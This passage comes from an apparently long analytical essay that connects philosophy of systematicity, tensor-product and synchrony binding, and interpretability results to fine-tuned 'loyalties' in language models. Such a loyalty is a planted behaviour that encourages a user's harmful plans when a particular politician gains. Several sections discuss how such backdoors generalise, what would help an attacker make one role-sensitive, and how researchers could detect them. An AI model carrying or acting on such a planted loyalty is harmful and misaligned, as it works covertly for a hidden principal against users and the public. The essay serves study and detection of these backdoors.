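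In *Language of Thought*, a 1997 analysis of the dispute, Aydede says that Fodor and Pylyshyn offer little support for this last step beyond asking how else it could work. Chalmers tested whether a process can respond to structure without first extracting the parts.

He used short sentences such as "John loves Michael", with five possible words in each position. That makes 125 active sentences, each with a passive counterpart. One network learned to compress every sentence into 13 numbers. A second learned to convert the numbers for an active sentence into the numbers for its passive, without unpacking either into words. After training on 75 pairs, it converted all 50 remaining sentences correctly, and it did equally well from passive to active. A network that had only memorised the 75 pairs should have done no better than chance on the other 50.

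This answers the objection that implicit parts can't affect what a network does. It's weaker evidence of generalisation, because the first network had trained on all 250 sentences, so the 50 new sentences were new only to the second network. A random draw of 75 sentences will also almost certainly include every name in every position it can occupy.

The two-stage design closely resembles fine-tuning, though. A language model has already learned to represent an enormous range of sentences, and fine-tuning then teaches it one more operation on those representations. In Chalmers's experiment, the new operation was systematic. But his examples covered the possible sentences evenly, whereas in the positive examples of a loyalty, A is always the one who gains.

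The parties never agreed on what to call such networks. Guarini argued in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* that Smolensky's approach explains how representations can be systematic without a classical system. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still thought Smolensky's approach failed. The most sensible view seems to be Aydede's, that a network has a language of thought if its representations combine in a regular way and its operations depend on how they are combined, however it stores the parts.

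Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a mind whose representations have structure but whose thoughts follow one another purely by association. In a footnote, they compare such a theory to "having the can but not the opener", because the mind's thinking makes no use of the structure. A fine-tuned model could have the same problem. It may represent who is trying to help whom, while its trained behaviour depends only on A's name and the user's extremism.

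### Possible but not guaranteed

Fodor and McLaughlin's second objection was that connectionism shows only that minds can be systematic. If systematicity is a law of human psychology, they argued, a theory must explain why minds *have* to be systematic. Even if someone builds a network that can represent "the girl loves John" whenever it can represent "John loves the girl", the same components could have been wired to pair "John loves the girl" with some unrelated thought instead.

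Chalmers called this a red herring. A brain with slightly different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody concludes that brains can't explain human thought. In his view, connectionists need an account of development on which any reasonable upbringing leads to a systematic network, and he admitted that nobody had one. Hadley doubted that any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's by Fodor and McLaughlin's standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the standard is too high for classical theories as well, because a programmer can easily write a symbolic program that recognises "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John".

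The objection therefore fails against connectionism, but it describes fine-tuning accurately. A network with the same architecture can learn either a systematic or an unsystematic rule, depending on its training data. Chalmers's defence doesn't help here, because it covers only reasonable conditions of development, and a set of conversations in which one politician always stands to gain doesn't provide them.

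Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate an unsystematic mind by imagining one that can infer "P" from "P and Q" only for premises it acquired on Tuesdays. They think this is absurd, and for people it is. But Lamerton and Roger's backdoored model is fairly similar, since it has a special response to one sentence about a sunset.

### From thought experiments to tests

Whether a network counts as systematic depends on which new cases it has to handle. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, Hadley distinguished several grades of systematicity. The weakest, which is the only one Chalmers's result meets, requires a network to handle new sequences of familiar words. *Strong systematicity* requires it to handle words in new positions. For example, it must recognise "Mary loves John" even if it has never seen "Mary" as a subject. The most demanding grade, strong semantic systematicity, also requires it to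 interpret the sentences correctly.

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published the best-known test of this kind, SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands such as "jump twice" or "walk left and run". A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. After training on a random four-fifths of the commands, the recurrent networks of the time, which read one word after another, translated 99.8% of the rest correctly.

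Lake and Baroni then changed the training data. In one version, "jump" appeared only by itself, while the other verbs appeared in all their combinations. The networks were trained on thousands of examples of "twice" and "left" and had learned to translate "jump" on its own, but the best of them correctly translated about 1% of the new commands containing "jump". When they withheld combinations of "turn left" instead, accuracy was about 90%, probably because the action of turning left also occurs in the translations of many other commands.

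The SCAN networks failed to generalise "jump" because their training data showed it in only one setting, so nothing in the data led them to treat it like other verbs. A politician who appears in the fine-tuning data for a loyalty only as a beneficiary is in a similar position. The parallel isn't exact, because a pretrained model was already trained on text showing that politician in many roles.

A follow-up by Loula, Baroni and Lake, also in 2018, had mixed results. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* reports that networks correctly interpreted commands containing "jump around right", a phrase that never appeared in training, and counts this as strong semantic systematicity. But the networks did very badly on commands longer, or even shorter, than those in their training data.

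Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023 and trained a small transformer on a long series of miniature invented languages. In each one, it saw a few examples and then had to interpret new combinations. Words changed meaning from one language to the next, so memorising them was useless. The network ended up about as accurate as human volunteers, who got roughly 81% of a similar task right, and it made errors on fewer than 1% of the "jump" commands that earlier networks had failed on. It still failed on SCAN commands that needed longer outputs than any in training.

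These experiments are now dated. They used small networks trained from scratch on one artificial task, and large language models had already overcome some of the failures before 2023. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google prompted an OpenAI coding model with a few examples of how to break a command into simpler ones, and it solved more than 99% of even the long commands.

The 2023 experiment still provides what Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, a mechanism that makes networks systematic. That mechanism was the training, which rewarded only rules that carried over to new combinations. Pretraining on a vast range of text may well do something similar for language models, since no model could memorise every combination it will have to predict.

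Recent work on the internal representations of such models supports this. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) tested three language models, including the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations that could fill either position. Probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy, and a formula that pairs each word with its role accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the models' vectors. McCoy and colleagues found that a formula of this type, fitted only to sentences where "scientist" is never the subject, still works for sentences where it is.

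That last result resembles Hadley's strong systematicity but differs from it, because the researchers withheld "scientist" as a subject only from their formula. The language model had surely seen the word as a subject many times during pretraining. The result shows that the model represents subjects in a regular way, but not what it would do with a word, or a behaviour, that it had learned in only one role.

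### What a systematic loyalty would do

Even if a language model's understanding is thoroughly systematic, a loyalty trained into it need not be, for two reasons.

Systematicity concerns what someone can think, not what they want. A voter who can imagine A beating B can also imagine B beating A, but may hope for only one of these outcomes. A loyalty is meant to be one-sided in the same way. The model does need to be systematic in recognising the situations that call for the loyalty, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument doesn't guarantee that it will be.

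Fodor and Pylyshyn also limit their claim to grammar. They say vocabulary really is like a phrase book, since someone can know the word "cat" without knowing what a deciduous conifer is. Fine-tuning a model on conversations about one politician is arguably closer to adding a word than to teaching it a grammar. The model gains one link between a situation and a response, and that link may or may not draw on its general ability to represent who does what to whom.

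The optimistic view has some support, since the second network in Chalmers's experiment did learn to use the structure that the first had encoded. If a model already represents who gains, training might likewise tie the behaviour to that representation as easily as to the name. This may have partly happened in Lamerton and Roger's positive-only model, which fired about half as often when A was the target, but a model with a fully systematic rule would hardly have fired in that case.

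The table compares three rules that a model might learn from examples in which A always gains. The entries follow from the rules, not from any experiment.

| Text | Systematic loyalty | A's name plus a harmful plan | "Helps A" plus a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user will harm B to help A | encourages | encourages | encourages |
| The user will harm A to help B | refuses | encourages | refuses |
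| The user will harm B to help C. A new law will help A | refuses | encourages | encourages |
| The user will harm B to stop B from hurting A | encourages | encourages | refuses |
| The user will harm B to stop B from helping A | refuses | encourages | encourages |

Lamerton and Roger's conversations cover the kinds of case in the first two rows. Those rows can expose a rule that depends only on the name, but the rule in the last column gives the right result in both. The final two rows are harder because the model has to work out A's interest from the whole sentence. The row where A loses out contains the phrase "helping A", and the row where A gains contains "hurting A".

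A model might also fail these cases because it doesn't understand the sentences, so a tester should ask it in a separate, neutral conversation whether the plan would be good or bad for A. If it answers correctly but still encourages the plan that hurts A, its loyalty isn't systematic even though its understanding is. This is a practical defect for whoever installed the loyalty, because the model will sometimes work against its principal while being able to tell that it is doing so.

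## Tensor products as a way to bind roles and fillers

A model can respond to who gains from a plan only if its internal vectors record who gains, and adding up word vectors loses that information. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes a general way to keep it, developed as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Smolensky thought the networks of the time were too weak to learn such a code on their own. He expected that if a network ever did, people would still need this kind of mathematics to explain how it stored a sentence. Researchers now use his construction to explain how language models store sentences.

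### Multiplying before adding

Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each number in f by each number in r. The result is the *tensor product* f ⊗ r, a grid with one row for each number in f and one column for each number in r. The code for a whole sentence is the sum of its grids:

S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

For "cats chase dogs", let cats = (1, 2) and dogs = (3, 1), with the roles subject = (0.6, 0.8) and object = (0.8, −0.6). The example omits the verb because it is the same in "dogs chase cats". The grid for cats as subject has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6). The grid for dogs as object has the rows (2.4, −1.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Adding the two grids gives the code in the middle column of the table.

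| | "Cats chase dogs" | "Dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Tensor products, top row | (3.0, −1.0) | (2.6, 1.8) |
| Tensor products, bottom row | (2.0, 1.0) | (2.2, −0.4) |

Plain addition gives both sentences the same code, while the tensor product codes differ in every entry.

To find the subject, we multiply each row of the grid by the subject vector, entry by entry, and add up the products. For "cats chase dogs", the top row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for cats. Doing the same with the object vector gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs. Smolensky calls this operation *unbinding*.

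It works here because the two role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so dogs contribute nothing when one reads the subject. Smolensky proved that exact unbinding is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If they overlap, though, one has to read with a specially computed vector u instead of the role vector itself:

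S u₁ = f₁, where u₁ · r₁ = 1 and u₁ · r = 0 for every other role r

The dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up.

Tensor products can still mix up two events in one text. Suppose a network stores the letter pairs "ab" and "cd" in one grid, using "first" and "second" as roles. The grid then records that a and c came first and that b and d came second, which is equally true of "ad" and "cb". The same confusion arises with the harmful plan and the new law in the previous section if the only role is "gains".

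The remedy is to use more specific roles, and Smolensky shows that a role can itself be a tensor product of smaller parts. "Gains from the user's plan" could combine "gains" with "the user's plan", and binding A to it would then multiply three vectors. The number of products grows quickly with each added vector, and three vectors of 100 numbers each produce a million.

### Leakage between similar principals

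Roles and fillers are interchangeable in a tensor product, so one can start from a role and find who fills it, or start from a person and find what happens to them. For a loyalty, it is natural to start from the person.

Let a and b be the vectors for A and B, both of length 1. Let x stand for what a text says about A, and y for what it says about B. The code is then

S = x ⊗ a + y ⊗ b

and reading it with A's vector gives

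S a = x (a · a) + y (b · a)

Since a has length 1, a · a is 1. The other product, b · a, is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, a common measure of similarity that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the cosine is 0.8, the reading is x + 0.8y, which is the text's full description of A plus its description of B at 80% strength. Smolensky calls this intrusion. If the vectors have different lengths, the cosine is multiplied by the length of B's vector divided by the length of A's.

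In "the user will harm A to help B", x is "is harmed" and y is "gains". Reading with A's vector therefore returns "gains" at 80% strength, although B is the one who gains in the text. A behaviour conditioned on A gaining might then fire, as the repaired toy model did when B was the similar politician.

Unrelated vectors leak much less. For random vectors of length 1 in N dimensions, Smolensky estimates the average size of the leak at √(2/(π(N − 1))), which is about 0.025 in 1,000 dimensions. A grid of that kind could hold about 40 bindings before the combined leaks were as large as the correct answer, even if none of them cancelled out. But the vectors for two similar politicians are probably not unrelated, because models tend to give similar things similar vectors.

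A different reading vector removes the leak:

u = (a − 0.8b) / 0.36

This vector satisfies u · a = 1 and u · b = 0, so S u = x exactly. Its length is 0.6 / 0.36, or about 1.67. A network's vectors also contain random variation and other information, and the longer reading vector amplifies random noise by the same factor of 1.67. This amplification rises steeply as a and b become more similar. At a cosine of 0.95 the corrected vector is 3.2 times as long as the original, and at 0.99 it is 7.1 times as long.

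A reader trained to minimize average error would therefore let some leakage through to reduce noise. Suppose the noise in each entry is 0.6 times as large as the content, and A's content and B's content are unrelated and equally large. The reader with the smallest average error then lets through B's content at 40% of the strength of A's.

Whether training finds the corrected vector depends on the learning rule and the examples. Smolensky compares two rules. Hebbian learning adds up the products of things that occur together, and it leaks whenever their vectors overlap. The Widrow–Hoff rule compares each output with the desired one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It can eliminate the leak if the vectors are linearly independent, but it has to go through the examples repeatedly.

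Modern networks also learn by reducing errors, but only errors that occur in the training data. A simple reader that starts with zero weights and is trained only on A ends up pointing along a, with the full leak of 0.8. Examples of B in which the behaviour should stay off push it towards u. This would explain why negative examples help.

Correcting for interference from one person can also increase interference from another. Put A at (1, 0) and B at (0.8, 0.6), so that u is (1, −1.33). Now add a politician C at (0.8, −0.6), who is as similar to A as B is but differs from A in the opposite direction. Reading with a picks up 0.8 of what the text says about C. Reading with u removes what the text says about B but picks up 1.6 of what it says about C, twice as much as before.

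Applying this to Lamerton and Roger's politician experiment is only an interpretation, because they didn't measure the vectors for A and the other politicians, and the share of conversations in which a behaviour appears isn't a linear reading of anything. It does make testable predictions. The politicians whose vectors in the original model have the highest cosine with A's should trigger the behaviour most often in the positive-only model. Negative examples about one of A's neighbours should do little to reduce misfires for neighbours in other directions, and may even increase them for some.

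### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

Tensor products matter here only if networks store sentences in something like this form. In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, used a method called DISCOVER to test whether they do.

A researcher first decides which fillers and roles a text contains, for instance its words and their grammatical positions. DISCOVER then tries to reproduce the network's own vector for the text with the formula

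vector ≈ W (f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + constant

where W is a matrix that turns the grid into a vector of the right size. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and the constant until the results come as close as possible to the network's vectors. Finally, the researcher puts the formula's vectors in place of the originals and checks whether the rest of the network still produces the correct output.

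Giving every word the same role, "present", serves as a control, since it reduces the formula to plain addition and records only which words occur. In small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters, this control did badly, while a formula whose roles gave each letter's position from both ends did very well. With that formula, all ten copies of one type of list-reversing network stayed at least 99.98% accurate.

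McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B, Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS 20B. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a whole sentence from the vector at its full stop. For sentences such as "the spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, even when it received the formula's vectors instead.

For longer sentences with subordinate clauses and passives, roles based on a word's position worked much better than roles based on grammar, even when the decoder had to produce a grammatical analysis. In these models, the vector at the full stop seems to store mainly word order. A behaviour that read only this vector might therefore depend on whether A is the last person mentioned, because who gains would be harder to extract.

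Because the decoder was a new network, this experiment shows what the vectors contain but not how the models use them. McCoy and colleagues went further with GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, by replacing the model's own vectors for the input in all layers, at every word that varied between examples. They left the vectors for the instructions unchanged. GPT-OSS then had to do six tasks from the replacements: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question.

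With roles suited to each task, accuracy on all six tasks stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the model's normal score. The best formula treated each word's vector as a sum of bindings for that word and all the words before it. Formulas that used only the word's own binding did worse, as did the control without roles.

### Moving a word, and predicting unseen pairs

The formula also lets researchers edit one binding without changing the others. To move "clever" from the subject to the object in the example from the first section, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the formula's vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective and added its vector for "clever" as the object's adjective. They counted an edit as successful if GPT-OSS answered as if it had read the altered text.

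| Edit | GPT-OSS answered as predicted |
|---|---|
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |

Across all 31 kinds of edit, including those that replaced a word without moving it, the average was 90.3%.

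Editing only a word's own vector was usually enough to replace the word, but it worked much less well for moving the word to another role. Information about roles therefore seems to be spread over the vectors of several words. If a researcher uses activation patching to study a loyalty and patches only the position of A's name, the patch could transfer who A is without transferring whether A gains. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the behaviour ignores roles.

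In some tests, McCoy and colleagues withheld pairings of word and position, such as "scientist" as a subject. The results count against the possibility that the formula fits the data by learning a separate entry for every pairing. If the network stored each pairing separately, one could not learn the missing entries from the training data and could only guess which leftover word belonged in which leftover position. With three unseen pairings, that guess would be right one time in six.

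The formula did much better than guessing for all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. It failed, as it should, on artificial networks that McCoy and colleagues built without systematic binding.

### From "well approximated by" to "uses"

An experiment on the board game Othello shows why a good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from Othello games. Earlier researchers found that its vectors nonetheless record the state of the board. The vectors show whether each of the 64 squares is empty, holds a piece of the player to move, or holds an opponent's piece. Reading this off takes 192 directions, one for each combination of square and state.

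Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe built from tensor products, with a vector for each square (the role) and a vector for each state (the filler). The probe recovered the board state with 99% accuracy using 57.5% as many parameters as the 192 separate directions. Ordinary compression of those directions to the same number of parameters reached 85%.

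They then trained the same kind of probe on artificial vectors, made by giving every combination of square and state its own random vector and adding up the 64 that applied to a given board. These sums have no tensor product structure, since the vector for a black piece on one square is unrelated to the vector for a black piece on another. The probe still reached 99%, so a tensor product probe can evidently read information that isn't stored as tensor products.

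The geometry of the vectors the probe learned is more informative. With OthelloGPT, about 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board, clearly more than with the random vectors. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in their vectors' similarity, compared with 24% for the random vectors. So OthelloGPT's 192 directions do share some structure, but Lee and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the model itself represents the board with tensor products.

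Interventions show that OthelloGPT uses the information about a square, but they also don't settle how to describe the way it stores that information. Using the probe to change what the model represented on a square changed its choice of legal moves almost exactly as the rules required. Pushing along one of the 192 separate directions worked about as well.

The same limitation applies to a result from Zhang and McCoy, who used a tensor product formula to imitate activation patching. They used the formula to calculate the difference between the vectors for "the linguist will see the student" and "the actor will see the student", instead of copying a vector from a run on the first sentence into a run on the second. In three language models, the effects of the calculated patches correlated with those of real patches at more than 0.999. But only the subject differed between the sentences, so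 a formula with a separate entry for "linguist as subject" could have predicted that difference too.

DISCOVER gives better evidence because it combines several tests. It has to rebuild whole vectors, which is harder than reading a few facts from them, and GPT-OSS has to keep working when the rebuilt vectors replace the originals. The formula must also predict pairings that were not used to fit it, and the edits change a word's role while keeping the word. GPT-OSS does use tensor products in these tasks, in the sense that its answers depend on parts of its vectors that correspond to particular words in particular roles.

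A good fit doesn't mean that the network multiplies filler vectors by role vectors. McCoy and colleagues say they are describing the finished vectors, not how the network produces them. Several rival binding schemes are also special cases of their formula, so a good fit can't show which of them a model has learned. It also doesn't show that the model distinguishes every role in the formula, because a formula with unnecessary roles can give them the same vector. For example, a good fit with separate roles for "gains from the plan" and "gains from the law" wouldn't by itself show that the model distinguishes the two.

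GPT-OSS's own bindings also match the formula only roughly. The decoder correctly reconstructed 71% of the longer sentences from the model's middle-layer vectors and 96% from the formula's versions of those vectors. And all six tasks have answers that a simple program could compute, which isn't true of judging whether a user's plan would benefit a politician.

### What a fine-tuned behaviour might read

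Suppose a language model does bind people to roles in this way. Fine-tuning adds something that reads the resulting vectors and turns a behaviour on or off, and it can read them in more than one way. Let S now use people as fillers and "gains" and "is harmed" as roles, and assume for simplicity that all these vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Two possible readers are

- a · S gains
- a · S (gains + is harmed)

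The upper formula gives 1 if A gains and 0 if A is harmed. The lower one gives 1 in both cases, so it detects A's presence but ignores A's role. Examples in which A always gains can't distinguish the two formulas, and neither can negative examples in which only other politicians appear. The model's vectors contain the binding either way, but the behaviour depends on it only under the upper formula.

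Without examples in which A is harmed, the outcome depends partly on what the training makes easiest. If the vectors are orthogonal, as assumed here, a simple reader trained on "the user will harm B to help A" learns to respond to A as the one who gains and B as the one harmed, and gives 0 when the roles are exchanged. This would help an attacker who wants a role-sensitive loyalty. But the vectors for roles can overlap, just as the vectors for people can. If "gains" and "is harmed" have a cosine of 0.5, perhaps because both describe someone affected by a plan, a reader tuned to A gaining responds at half strength when A is harmed. This overlap could explain why the positive-only model fired about half as often when A was the target, but so could the warmer tone of A's supporters.

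Some of McCoy and colleagues' smaller experiments support the worry that networks learn no more structure than a task requires. When they trained networks to put letters into alphabetical order, which makes the original order irrelevant, the formula without roles fitted reasonably well, though it had failed on networks that had to copy or reverse lists. Most of the sorting networks still kept some information about order, and one fine-tuning run won't make a language model lose its grammar. However, that run puts no more pressure on the model to use word order for the new behaviour than the sorting task put on those networks to use the original letter order.

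They also discuss the older puzzle of why networks with well-structured vectors often generalise badly to new combinations. In a 2020 experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop structured vectors only for combinations in its training data. This could be a problem for a little-known or fictional principal who first appears in the fine-tuning data, always as the beneficiary.

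Role edits could show which of the two readers a loyalty uses. A researcher could edit the model's vectors so that A becomes the victim and B the beneficiary, then ask the model who gains and watch the trained behaviour. If the answer changes to B but the model keeps encouraging the plan, the behaviour does not depend on a binding that the rest of the model uses. The main obstacle is that DISCOVER needs the roles specified in advance and has so far been tested on short texts with a known structure. A loyalty like the one to A appears over a long conversation, in which nobody may say outright who stands to gain.

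## Binding by synchronised activity

Tensor products use the values in a vector to record who fills which role. Timing can carry the same information. If two neurons fire in step, that could mean the things they represent belong together.

*The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (von der Malsburg, 1981) proposed binding by synchronised activity because standard theories of the brain had no way to express relations between active cells. Suppose some cells respond to colours and others to shapes. A red square next to a green circle then activates the same cells as a green square next to a red circle. The brain can't have a separate cell for every combination, because there are more possible combinations than cells. If timing binds features, the cells for "red" and "square" fire together in the first scene, and those for "green" and "circle" fire together at other moments. The grouping can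 change quickly, so the same few cells can represent any combination.

People sometimes combine features wrongly. *Solving the binding problem* (Roelfsema, 2023) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed people coloured letters. Someone who had seen a blue T and a brown R might report a brown T. DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, made the same kind of mistake. Asked for a blue zebra and a red giraffe, it drew a red zebra and a blue giraffe.

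### The evidence from brains

The best-known evidence for von der Malsburg's idea comes from experiments on cats that Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues published in 1989. At many places in the visual cortex, cells fired in bursts roughly 40 times a second. Firing at two sites about 7 millimetres apart was most strongly correlated when a single long bar of light stimulated both, less so with two separate bars, and least when the two bars moved in opposite directions.

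Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, doubted both the evidence and the theory. The comparison of distant sites relied on two published cases. Singer's laboratory found rhythmic firing at about half of sites, but most other laboratories found it at only 2–5%.

Their more basic objection was that synchrony could only signal the result of binding. The brain must first work out which edges belong to which object, and the theory doesn't explain how. Other cells must then react to the synchrony. But a cell that fires only when a particular set of inputs coincides is a detector for that combination, and the theory was supposed to make such detectors unnecessary.

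Coincidences also happen by chance. Shadlen and Movshon imagined a cell with ten inputs, each firing at random ten times a second. Four of the inputs would fire within 5 milliseconds only about once a second, so a coincidence could serve as a signal. A real cortical cell, however, receives several hundred excitatory signals for every one it sends, and many of these arrive together anyway. The rhythm also limits the number of separate groups. If synchrony is accurate to within 5–10 milliseconds, a 25-millisecond cycle can hold only two to five.

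Later experiments mostly went against the theory. *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) used partly hidden objects to test cells in a motion-sensitive area of the visual cortex, and found that synchrony depended little on which features belonged together. Roelfsema reviews a study in which monkeys mentally traced one of two curves. Cells responding to the same curve were no more synchronised than cells responding to different curves, and one monkey showed no synchrony. He concludes that synchrony is unrelated to binding, and that the brain groups an object's features by raising the firing rates of the cells that respond to them.

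The visual cortex therefore probably doesn't bind features by synchrony. The idea is still useful for understanding artificial networks, because one model based on it specifies every step, including how a detector reads the bindings.

### John, Mary and the book

Shastri and Ajjanagadde designed a network that uses synchrony to reason about who did what (*From simple associations to systematic reasoning*, 1990). They called the model SHRUTI in the 1993 journal version of the same title.

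The network has a node for each person or thing and a node for each role in an event, such as the giver, recipient and gift in an act of giving. Each active node fires once per cycle, and a role's node fires in the same *phase*, or slot within the cycle, as the node for the person or thing that fills the role.

| Sentence | John's phase | Mary's phase | The book's phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| John gave Mary the book | giver | recipient | gift |
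| Mary gave John the book | recipient | giver | gift |

Both sentences activate the same six nodes, so knowing only which nodes are active isn't enough to tell the sentences apart. The binding depends on which role shares John's phase, whichever phase that is.

Rules are connections between roles. One rule is that whoever receives something owns it, so the recipient node connects to the owner node and the gift node to the node for the thing owned. Each node fires in phase with its input, so "owner" fires in phase with Mary after one 10-millisecond cycle. A second rule, that owners can sell what they own, adds "potential seller" to Mary's phase one cycle later. The same connections lead from "Mary gave John the book" to the conclusion that John can sell it. The time this takes depends on the length of the chain of reasoning, not on how many rules the network stores.

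Mary's three roles share one phase, so the number of phases limits how many entities the network can hold, but not how many bindings. With pulses of 1 millisecond, ten phases fit into a 10-millisecond cycle. Shastri and Ajjanagadde put the practical limit at about seven, because timing errors make neighbouring phases overlap. Those errors also build up over a chain of reasoning. If each connection shifts the timing by up to 5% of a pulse, the network can safely follow four connections with seven entities, or ten connections with five.

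The basic model can't represent two events of the same kind at once. If John gives Mary a book while Susan gives Tom a car, "giver" must fire with both John and Susan, and "recipient" with both Mary and Tom, so the firing doesn't show who gave to whom. Tensor products have the same problem when a harmful plan and a new law share the role "gains". Shastri and Ajjanagadde outline an extension that handles several events of one kind.

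### Stored facts as detectors

These rhythms last only a few hundred milliseconds, so the network needs another way to remember that John gave Mary the book. It stores the fact as a permanent detector, wired as follows:

1. While any act of giving is active, a node for "give" sends the detector a continuous signal. The detector fires only if the signal lasts a whole cycle without interruption.
2. Each role node interrupts the signal whenever it fires.
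3. The node for the stored filler of that role cancels the interruption if it fires at the same moment.

For this fact, John's node cancels the interruption from "giver", Mary's node cancels the one from "recipient", and the book's node cancels the one from "gift". When the network represents "John gave Mary the book", each role fires at the same time as its stored filler, so the signal gets through and the detector fires.

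When the network represents "Mary gave John the book", "giver" fires in phase with Mary. John's node is silent then, so nothing cancels the interruption, and the detector stays off even though John, Mary and the book are all active. Shadlen and Movshon said that anything that reads synchrony must depend on a particular combination, and this detector does. But the network needs such detectors only for the facts it stores permanently, not for every combination it may have to represent.

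Shastri and Ajjanagadde use timing for temporary bindings because wiring them would require a connection between every role and every possible filler, and they estimate that there are hundreds of thousands of possible fillers. They don't explain how a temporary pattern becomes a stored fact. Shastri's later paper, *A Model of Rapid Memory Formation in the Hippocampal System*, proposes that the hippocampus turns a passing pattern of activity into lasting changes in connection strength.

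### Artificial networks with phases

Most recent networks of this kind build on the Kuramoto model, a standard description of how oscillators fall into step. If θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, then

rate of change of θᵢ = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where ωᵢ is the oscillator's own speed. A positive coupling Jᵢⱼ pulls the phases of i and j together, and a negative one pushes them apart.

Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, replaced ordinary artificial neurons with a generalised version of these oscillators. In one test, their network had to separate the objects in computer-generated images without having seen correct answers in training. It scored 88.5 out of 100, compared with 62.4 for Slot Attention, a well-known method that assigns each object to its own compartment, and 92.9 for the best competing method in their comparison. With camouflaged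 objects, their network scored 77.0 and the best competing method 86.2. Earlier synchrony models had worked mainly on simple artificial images.

Muzellec, Alamia and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics*, built a network that recognises overlapping handwritten digits. The strength of each unit's activity shows how strongly a feature is present, and its phase shows which digit the feature belongs to. The phases of two digits settle at nearly opposite points of the cycle. A 9 can have different phases in different images, just as John can have any phase in Shastri and Ajjanagadde's model. The network classified the digits better than similar networks without phases and than one with phases but no synchronisation.

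This partly answers the objection that synchrony doesn't explain how binding is computed, because the network learns which units should synchronise with each other. However, the training objective aided this learning by directly rewarding similar phases within a group and opposed phases between groups.

*From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism* (2026) reported a network of spiking units in which two simple shapes settled into alternating firing windows. Like the other two networks, it groups features into objects. None of these experiments tests roles, such as who harms whom.

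Researchers have also added phases to the architecture behind language models. In *Selective Synchronization Attention* (2026), the alignment of two tokens' phases determines how much information passes between them, and tokens that are out of step exchange none. *Kuramoto Attention* (Nunley, 2026) gives each token a set of phases, which move towards the average phases of the earlier tokens it attends to, or away from them if a learned setting is negative.

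Nunley compared small models of this type with standard transformers of the same size. With 5 million parameters, the new models predicted computer code slightly better, by 0.010 bits per byte on the test data. With 1 million, they did slightly worse. These results are respectable for an unusual design, but the models are tiny, and predicting text well doesn't show that the phases bind people to roles.

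### What a loyalty has to store

Standard transformers have no phases of this kind. Many rotate some of their internal vectors by an angle, but that angle depends on a token's position in the text, not on which name and role belong together.

Attention does something similar by moving information between tokens, so the vector at one position can represent both a person and that person's role. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets attention this way. Language models also seem to use internal identifiers to link entities to their attributes.

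*From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025) argues that transformers don't represent roles independently of their fillers, citing the muddled pictures they can produce when asked for an unusual arrangement of objects. It allows that attention may substitute for the brain's way of binding. But mistakes in pictures are weak evidence about how transformers handle text, and McCoy and colleagues' success in moving words between roles inside GPT-OSS counts against the paper's claim about roles.

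Whatever the mechanism, a transformer's bindings for a conversation exist in its activations and disappear when the conversation ends. A prompt that tells the model to favour A also has only a temporary effect. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which persist across conversations. So even if a model correctly represents who gains from every plan it reads, fine-tuning must still store a detector that uses this information.

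Shastri and Ajjanagadde's design shows what the stored detector has to do. Suppose a network represents a user's harmful plan with nodes for the roles "victim" and "beneficiary". As in their model, the "beneficiary" node blocks the signal to the detector unless A's node fires at the same time. The detector ignores the "victim" node, and the new law in the third row of the table has its own role nodes. The table compares this detector with one that needs only A's name and a harmful plan.

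| Text | Name detector | Role detector |
|---|---|---|
| The user will harm B to help A | fires | fires |
| The user will harm A to help B | fires | stays off |
| The user will harm B to help C. A new law will help A | fires | stays off |
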